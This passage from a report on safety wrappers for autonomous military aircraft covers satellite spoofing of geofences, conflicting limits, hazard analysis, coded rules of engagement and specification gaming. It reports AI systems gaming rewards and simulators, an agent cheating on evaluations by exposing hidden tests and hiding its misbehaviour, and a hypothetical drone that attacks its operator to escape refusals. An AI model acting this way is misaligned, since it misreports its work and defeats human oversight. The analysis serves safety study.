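The 95% is an average over all images, so it can hide failures on one kind of object. If ambulances make up 2% of the labelled images, the list could leave out the true answer for every ambulance and still include it for 95% of images overall, as long as it included it for 97% of the other images. Engineers can set a separate cut-off for each type of vehicle, but then they need enough labelled images of each.

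The guarantee also assumes that new images resemble the labelled ones. Scarbro and colleagues note that the shield undermines this assumption, because a shielded robot visits different positions from the unshielded robot that supplied the images. They suggest collecting new images with the shield on and repeating the process, but have not yet tested whether this restores the guarantee. A military opponent would deliberately use camouflage and decoys to break this assumption.

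### False positions behind a geofence

Most aircraft get their position at least partly from satellites, whose signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground. An enemy can jam these signals, which leaves the receiver without a position, or spoof them by broadcasting imitations that make the receiver compute a false one. Spoofing is worse for a wrapper because no data appears to be missing.

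In June 2012, Todd Humphreys and his group at the University of Texas at Austin spoofed a small helicopter drone in a demonstration for the US government at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. While the drone hovered on autopilot, the group used a transmitter several hundred metres away to take over its satellite receiver and make the drone appear to be rising. The autopilot responded by descending, and a safety pilot had to take manual control to keep the drone from hitting the ground.

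A wrapper that shared the drone's receiver would not have helped. An altitude floor would not have triggered, because the drone appeared to be moving away from it, and a ceiling might have pushed the drone down harder. A spoofer who shifts an aircraft's measured position by 2 km can let it cross a geofence by 2 km, or make the wrapper turn it back when it is far from the fence.

The main defence is a second source of position that an enemy cannot jam or spoof. Inertial navigation adds up the aircraft's measured accelerations and needs no outside signal. A good aircraft system drifts by about one nautical mile per hour, so after ten minutes of jamming the position is uncertain by some 300 metres, and the filter should move its fence inwards by at least that much. The inertial system will also expose a spoofer who suddenly moves the position by 2 km, but not one who moves it by half a metre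 per second, which is about the system's own drift. Over half an hour, that slow shift adds up to 900 metres.

Other defences close part of this gap. Encrypted military signals are much harder to imitate, although an enemy can record and rebroadcast them. Antennas can reject signals from the wrong direction, and the system can compare camera or radar images of the ground with a stored map. Each defence adds cost and another component whose failure engineers have to consider.

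### When the limits conflict

The safe set assumes that some command keeps the aircraft inside all its limits at once, but sometimes no such command exists. Suppose an aircraft is flying at 250 m/s along a geofence 200 metres to its right, with no room to climb or dive, when another aircraft approaches from the left on a collision course. To pass 500 feet away, the first aircraft has to move about 150 metres to the right. That takes 2.9 seconds at 75 degrees of bank, ignoring the time to roll.

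By then the aircraft is heading 24 degrees towards the fence, and it moves another 150 metres sideways before it is parallel to the fence again, which puts it about 100 metres over. With 4.1 seconds of warning, it could turn right and then back left, move the same 150 metres sideways and finish parallel to the fence, about 50 metres inside. So the aircraft can respect both limits if its sensors detect the other aircraft 1.2 seconds earlier.

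Molnar and colleagues combine a geofence and collision avoidance by merging the separate margins into one:

h = −(1/κ) ln( e^(−κh₁) + e^(−κh₂) + … )

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the distances to each limit, and κ is a constant. The combined margin is always less than the smallest distance. With three limits and the paper's value of κ, it can be up to 157 metres less, so an aircraft 157 metres from all three would have a combined margin of zero. This keeps the aircraft well away from corners where several limits meet.

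In the paper's simulation, another aircraft approached while the protected one flew near two geofences. The filter made the protected aircraft accelerate, climb and turn left to avoid a collision, then turn right to stay inside the fences. But the dangers came one after the other, so the filter had time to deal with each. The guarantee fails if the limits require contradictory commands, and the paper calls the general question of when limits are compatible an open problem.

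Merging the limits also treats them as equally important. Guardrails does the same, taking the smallest margin and flying the same backup turn whichever limit is in danger. Its 4 g cap is an exception because it applies to every command. If only a 5 g pull could keep the aircraft above the altitude floor, Guardrails would let it go through the floor, so the cap in effect ranks above the floor.

Designers can rank two limits by letting the filter break the less important one, with a penalty, when no command satisfies both. This makes the less important limit a soft one. Airliners already rank limits. Their collision-avoidance system does not issue instructions to descend when the aircraft is below about 1,100 feet, and ground-proximity warnings take priority over its advice.

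Unclear priority between conflicting instructions can be fatal. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, an air traffic controller told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend while their collision-avoidance system signaled them to climb. They followed the controller. The other aircraft's crew also descended, following their own system, and the collision killed 71 people. Pilots now have firm instructions to follow the system over the controller.

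For a fighter in training, avoiding the ground and other aircraft should probably rank above staying inside the geofence, because hitting either is deadly. On a tense border, a commander might reasonably rank the geofence higher.

### A hazard analysis of a wrapped neural network

The formation-flight study mentioned earlier, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, looks for ways such an arrangement can go wrong. In its hypothetical test, Have Leash, the network flies the wingman, and the wrapper has to keep the wingman inside a geofence and clear of the crewed lead aircraft.

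Traditional safety analysis looks for parts that break. STPA, the method used here, also looks for accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. The analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They then diagram the commands and information that people and components send one another. For each signal, they ask whether it could cause a hazard by being present when it should not be, being absent, coming too early or too late, or lasting too long or too short a time. From each answer they develop a scenario and then a requirement.

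The analysis lists six hazards. The aircraft could come too close to another aircraft or the ground, go out of control, leave its permitted airspace or manoeuvre violently enough to hurt the pilot or damage itself. It could also lose its test data or fail to fly the planned test.

Several scenarios concern bad information. The wrapper keeps the wingman clear of the lead using a position that the lead measures and transmits, so a faulty sensor on the lead can defeat the wrapper on the wingman. The requirements therefore have the lead check each value before sending it and the wingman check it again on receipt. The wrapper must also compare its inputs with their recent history and with what an aircraft can physically do. If a value is unreasonable, the wrapper must alert the safety pilot that it is in a failed state. These checks would catch a sudden jump in position but probably not spoofing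 that changes the position gradually. They also depend on the lead reporting its position, which an enemy aircraft would not do.

Other scenarios involve no faulty sensor. An engineer could turn the wrapper off and then back on when the aircraft is already too close to the lead, so the interface has to check the distance first. Someone could enter a geofence in the wrong units. The wrapper also has no information about wakes, so it could steer the wingman into the turbulence behind the lead. The analysts leave that danger to the safety pilot.

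The analysis handles conflicts partly by nesting the limits. The wrapper must stay within the narrower flight envelope that the test aircraft's safety trips enforce, so that its corrections do not set off the trips. The wrapper must alert the pilot if it cannot find a safe command, and control passes to the pilot if it produces no command at all.

In many of the scenarios, the safety pilot is the final defence. The analysts note that the pilot can check the instruments by looking out of the window, a source of information independent of the aircraft's sensors. An uncrewed jet would need a substitute. The analysts do not estimate how likely any scenario is, and they leave designers to set the acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms later. They describe their requirements as at an early research stage.

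### Can engagement rules become code?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known case for writing engagement rules as code in *Governing Lethal Behavior* (2007). He proposed an "ethical governor", a wrapper that allows a weapon to fire only if a rule of engagement calls for it and the law of war does not forbid it. He later tested the governor in a simulation based on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, when American forces watched Taliban fighters gather at a cemetery and held their fire. The governor also blocked the attack, because the target was in a cemetery.

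The argument is strong for rules about area and time. Commanders already express them as coordinates and clock times, and a computer can apply them more consistently than a tired operator. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to keep within a time frame and a geographic area, which presupposes that they can. The argument also holds for limits on target type if the targets are few and distinctive, such as a particular model of air-defence radar that can be identified by its emissions.

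*Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, argues that telling civilians from fighters often depends on understanding what people intend. In its example, a frightened mother runs after her children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human can recognise what is happening, but a machine might detect only people running towards it, two of them armed.

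American rules of engagement define hostile intent as the threat of an imminent use of force. Code can approximate this with signs such as speed, heading or a failure to answer radio calls, but the same signs can mean different things. In 1987 the frigate USS *Stark* did not fire on an approaching Iraqi jet, which hit it with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. A year later the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner it had mistaken for an attacking fighter, killing all 290 people aboard. These were human mistakes and do not show that code would do worse, but they do show that nobody has a reliable set of signs to encode.

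Proportionality is even harder. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can estimate how many people a bomb would injure, but military advantage has no unit of measurement, and there is no agreed threshold for "excessive". Arkin's governor avoids this problem by taking the target's military importance as an input from humans, then looking for a weapon and aiming point that keep civilian harm within what that importance allows. The critics would reply that the human has then made the legal judgement and the code has only done the arithmetic, so the two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to.

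Commanders normally keep the right to defend their units whatever the other rules say. In code, the rule becomes "fire only if the area, time, target and authorisation are all correct, or if under attack". A mistake about one of the first four conditions may not cause a wrong shot, because the other three must also pass. But a false alarm about an attack is enough to cause one, because the "or" bypasses all four.

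Arkin argues that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. This argument applies to a robot operating alone, but not to a drone whose job is to defend the piloted fighter beside it.

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects cannot be sufficiently predicted. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. Most of these are the kinds of limits that software can enforce best.

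### The record of fielded weapons

No government has published a record of how often its autonomous weapons stayed within limits on area, time or target type. The best public evidence comes from accidents with older air-defence systems, which used hand-written classification software.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew fired in self-defence. The British inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's crew had applied a reasonable rule about incoming missiles to a misclassified aircraft. Ten days later another Patriot missile killed the pilot of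 a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misclassified his jet as a ballistic missile.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the campaign. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engaged, a worse ratio than in the last row of the table above. The board concluded that with so many chances for error, even very rare misclassifications could bring down friendly aircraft.

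Evidence about newer weapons is thinner. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones, including the Turkish Kargu-2, that could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish whether any of the drones had selected a target on its own, and the manufacturer said that the Kargu-2 attacks only on an operator's command.

The Patriot cases became public largely because the victims were allies, whose governments investigated. If an autonomous weapon hit a civilian lorry behind enemy lines, the side that fired it might never learn of the mistake.

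## Comparison with specification gaming

The Patriot batteries fired on friendly aircraft because their information was wrong. A learned policy with perfect information can still defeat a rule's purpose if the rule as written differs from what its designers wanted. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and reports about 60 collected examples. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but it was rewarded for the height of the red block's underside, so it turned the block upside down instead.

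Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, sort cases of specification gaming by whether the flaw is in the reward or the simulator. In the first kind, the reward encourages the wrong behavior, and designers usually have to rewrite it. In the second, the reward is reasonable but the simulator permits something its designers never considered, so they usually have to repair the simulator. Many examples involve a bit of both.

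### A boat race and a game of hide-and-seek

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of a faulty reward, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

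Neither the reward nor the track alone was enough to make the boat circle. Dharna and colleagues think the boat would probably not have circled if the course had no lagoon or the targets had been elsewhere. The air-combat policy that Selmonaj and colleagues trained seems similar. They rewarded it for every step spent far from an opponent, and it then left the permitted area more often.

The hide-and-seek agents that Dharna and colleagues describe exploited their simulator. Two teams learned the game in a playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The physics software let an agent push itself along even when it was not standing on the ground, so the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle to send it through the outer wall, where the seekers could not use it.

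An earlier version of the playground had no outer wall, so the hiders took a piece of wall to hide behind and ran away indefinitely. The researchers then added a physical boundary and a penalty for going far outside it, as a cautious engineer would do for a geofence.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes an older example from aviation, in which a researcher in 1997 used simulated evolution to design a brake for aircraft landing on a carrier. The search found designs that applied enormous force. The force value was too large for the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

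The case closest to a wrapper comes from the strategy game StarCraft II. Agents learning to control small armies seemed to be improving, but when the researchers watched them play, they saw that the agents had learned to leave the area in which the training software let them control their units. The game's built-in program then took over and fought rather well. A geofence with a backup controller has the same structure. If the backup flies better than the policy in some situation and nothing penalises interventions, the policy can learn to fly towards the fence. This is a more purposeful form of the dependence on wrappers seen in the docking tests. The StarCraft researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in program no longer took over.

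### When a proxy reward can be gamed

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse et al. (2022) asked whether designers could avoid reward hacking by choosing a simplified but safe reward. They compared a proxy, the reward used in training, with the true reward, which captures everything the designers care about. A proxy is unhackable if no change of policy that raises its expected total can lower the expected total of the true reward.

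Suppose training gives a fighter policy 1 for a win and subtracts 1 for each broken separation rule, while the commander would subtract 3. A change of tactics adds Δw wins and Δv violations per fight on average. The proxy rises by Δw − Δv and the true reward by Δw − 3Δv, so any change with

Δv < Δw < 3Δv

looks like an improvement in training and is a loss to the commander. A tactic that wins 10 more fights in a hundred at the cost of 5 more violations raises the proxy by 0.05 per fight and lowers the true reward by 0.05.

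The same argument holds in general. A policy's expected total reward is a sum over all state-action pairs, with each pair's reward multiplied by how often the policy reaches it. Two different rewards nearly always leave a gap like the one above, and if training can adjust the policy in every direction, some adjustment will land in that gap. Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a proxy can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem and includes the other harmless case, in which both rewards rank every policy in the same order.

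For a soft limit, the designer could in principle match the reward to the commander's preferences by setting the penalty for a violation equal to the reward for the number of wins the commander would trade for it. No finite penalty can do this if the commander would not accept a violation for any number of wins.

The result has exceptions. If the choice is among a finite list of policies, each reward is unhackable with respect to some other, non-trivial reward, subject to a minor condition that the original proof overlooked and the 2026 paper adds. Heron made such a choice when it picked its AlphaDogfight entry from the winners of its league. But the theorem guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, and Heron's reward may not have been one. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the loss is, or whether training would ever find the bad policy.

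A less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) attributes to Laidlaw and colleagues, counts a proxy as hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than a reference policy. Suppose the reference wins half its fights without a violation, for a true reward of 0.5. A trained policy with 70% wins and 5 violations per hundred fights scores 0.55, so it would not count as hacking even if some training steps lowered its true reward. This definition is probably closer to what most engineers mean by hacking, but it permits violations as long as enough wins offset them.

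*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory from faulty rewards to faulty simulators. A simulator is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true ranking is the reverse. If a simulator understates the height an F-16 loses in a pull-out by 100 feet, a tactic that clears the hard deck by 50 feet in simulation will go 50 feet below it in flight. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, and it finds no general guarantee against them for finite sets either. Its more practical result tolerates small errors and derives a time horizon within which larger ones cannot occur. Run-time assurance similarly relies on its model only for the few seconds of a backup manoeuvre.

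### What happens as agents improve

A faulty reward can do more harm when the agent is more capable. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments with faulty proxy rewards and varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the network, the fineness of its actions, the noise in its observations and the length of training. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases, agents past a certain capability threshold switched to a different kind of behaviour and the true reward fell sharply.

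The ACE engineers altered their software throughout the flight tests. If a policy's behaviour changed abruptly between two versions, clean flights of the earlier version would be poor evidence about the later one. Pan and colleagues proposed that developers train detectors to spot aberrant policies, and tested several simple ones.

Greater capability can reduce violations. In the earlier example of a pass at 500 feet, the more accurate policy broke the limit less often because every violation carried a penalty. In Pan's study, by contrast, the rewards did not match the intended goals, so more capable agents departed further from those goals.

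A stronger agent may also find a fault that weaker ones missed. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent trained to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down in the dungeon game NetHack. It succeeded in 40% of attempts, far more than its developers expected, but recordings showed that it never left the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which caused hallucinations that made nearby monsters change their appearance at random. It then waited until one of them looked like the Oracle, which counted as success because the software checked for the Oracle by appearance. Earlier algorithms had trained in the same environment without discovering this, so a simulator that older agents never exploited may still have such faults.

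### The drone that attacked its operator

A widely repeated story about a weapon gaming its objective describes a test that never took place. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the Society's report, reproduced in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A “Thought Experiment”*, he described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each attack. Refusals kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. The team then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the refusals.

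The story spread quickly. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* records that the Society added a correction to its report on 2 June. Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run it and would not need to run it to see that it was "a plausible outcome".

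Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek denied that the service had conducted any such simulation and called the remarks anecdotal (Defense One, *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report 'Anecdotal'*, 2023). The War Zone questioned how much headquarters would know about an obscure test at Eglin Air Force Base, but Hamilton commanded the test group there and withdrew the claim himself. The story is therefore not evidence of how any system behaves.

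The thought experiment about a drone that kills its operator depends on whether the drone needs approval before it fires, which the story leaves unclear. Suppose there are ten missile sites, each worth one point, and the operator would refuse three. If the drone may fire unless someone stops it, killing the operator raises its score from 7 to 10, and only a penalty above 3 would deter it. Destroying the operator's communication tower brings the same gain without that penalty. If the drone may fire only after a human approves, killing the operator lowers its score from 7 to 0.

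In Hamilton's account, a human made the final decision, so the simulated drone could have attacked the operator only if it was able to fire without approval. The weapon-release gate described earlier would also have blocked the shot, since nobody had authorised the operator as a target. The War Zone similarly asked why the drone only lost points for attacking its own side, when a geofence or similar control could have prevented it from doing so.

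A model-free algorithm would also have had to discover the tactic by chance. That requires a simulator in which the operator is a physical target and his death stops the refusals, and designers seldom model either. The thought experiment is most relevant to systems that act under human monitoring instead of on a human's order, like those the Joint Staff's revised doctrine anticipates.

### Language-model agents

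The best recent evidence of specification gaming comes from language models that work as agents, writing and running code to complete a task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on 26 June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts.

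| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The suite has over 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, so an estimate of 270 hours extrapolates far beyond the longest task. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval in the second row. METR also believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and METR reports that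 this changed none of its conclusions.

AlphaDogfight's scores would be just as sensitive to a change in the rules. Falco's 16–4 score in the final might have been very different if the judges had counted each pass inside 500 feet as a loss for the aircraft that caused it.

Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's strategies broke rules stated in the task, so the model did more than exploit gaps. METR also reports that the model concealed some of its misbehaviour, and that OpenAI told METR about internal incidents in which the model tried to get round restrictions. METR finds it reassuring that OpenAI caught these incidents. It would worry more if a later model showed far fewer, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection.

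A model can also game another model. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that listed advanced skills for trivial code, and the second copied them into its labels. The researchers solved the problem by showing the second model the code without the comments.

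### Testing the parallel with air combat

Falco's near-collisions resemble specification gaming. Dharna and colleagues observe that people use common sense or physical intuition to respect many limits that nobody has written down, while a learned agent respects only the limits its designers have implemented. But behavior counts as specification gaming only if the agent also misses the intended outcome, and the air-combat cases differ on whether it does.

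| Case | Raised the agent's score? | Broke a rule in force? | Missed the intended outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat circling in the lagoon | Yes | No | Yes, it never finished the race |
| Falco's head-on shots | Yes | No, the contest had no separation rule | No, it shot its opponents down |
| Heron's early dives through the hard deck | Possibly, compared with being shot | Yes | Yes, it lost the fight |
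| PHANG-MAN breaking off inside 800 feet | Probably in training, not in the contest | No | Partly, it gave up damage |
| GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden answers | Only if cheating counts | Yes | Yes, it did not solve the task |

Falco's tactic was not specification gaming, because the AlphaDogfight contest left out the 500-foot rule and the only goal was to get kills. Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN, is a better example if its habit of breaking off early came from its training reward, though in that case the faulty reward made the agent safer.

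The boat is a striking example because a person playing the game would try to finish the race. Banger, the human F-16 instructor, complicates the comparison further because he also broke the 500-foot rule, although Falco's head-on passes left him little choice. His violations still suggest that the contest's incentives explain a good part of what happened, and that the learning method explains less.

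Physical limits are also easier to check than most objectives. An altimeter or a range radar shows whether an aircraft broke a limit, regardless of how much reward the policy collected. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats reward hacking as a daily engineering problem and recommends logging the real measures of a task separately from the reward. Its example is a drone that earns reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low, which a developer who plots battery charge will notice. METR had no comparable instrument for cheating and had to detect it from the model's behavior.

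This advantage disappears when the policy can influence the measurement. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged from video whether a robot hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. A fighter policy rewarded for every shot the gate allows could exploit the target classifier in the same way, so the comparison with specification gaming is close for target identity.

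Language-model agents can find exploits during a task, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, whereas a fighter policy with frozen weights does not learn in flight. It must have learned any exploit it uses in the simulator, where engineers can look for it beforehand. But their tests can mislead them. In an experiment with simulated organisms, also in Dharna's collection, researchers removed every mutant that reproduced faster than its parent in a separate test environment. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing while it lasted. Similarly, a developer who repeatedly discards policies that cross the hard deck in the same few test scenarios may end up with policies that respect the deck mainly in those scenarios.

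### Whether the comparison helps

Krakovna and colleagues give the strongest reason to take the comparison seriously. They count the training environment as part of the specification, and they argue that simulator bugs matter outside simulators because the underlying problem is "a failure of abstraction", an assumption the designers may not have noticed making. A wrapper whose model leaves out wind has the same problem. A team that accepts this argument will write down what its simulator and filter assume, and look for states in which a policy would benefit if those assumptions were wrong. Hamilton made a looser version of the argument after his correction, saying that his example, though hypothetical, still illustrated real challenges.

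The War Zone's question about the geofence points to the main objection, that talk of gaming directs attention to rewards and penalties when engineers can often block the act itself for altitude, area and authorisation. Banger's approval of Falco's head-on shot as a combat tactic suggests another objection, that calling the shot a loophole would treat a useful tactic as a defect. Krakovna and colleagues concede part of this. They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from the flipped Lego block to Move 37, the surprising move that helped the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and they know of no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. Falco's shot would be near the Move 37 end in a war and near the Lego end in a training exercise with a friendly pilot.
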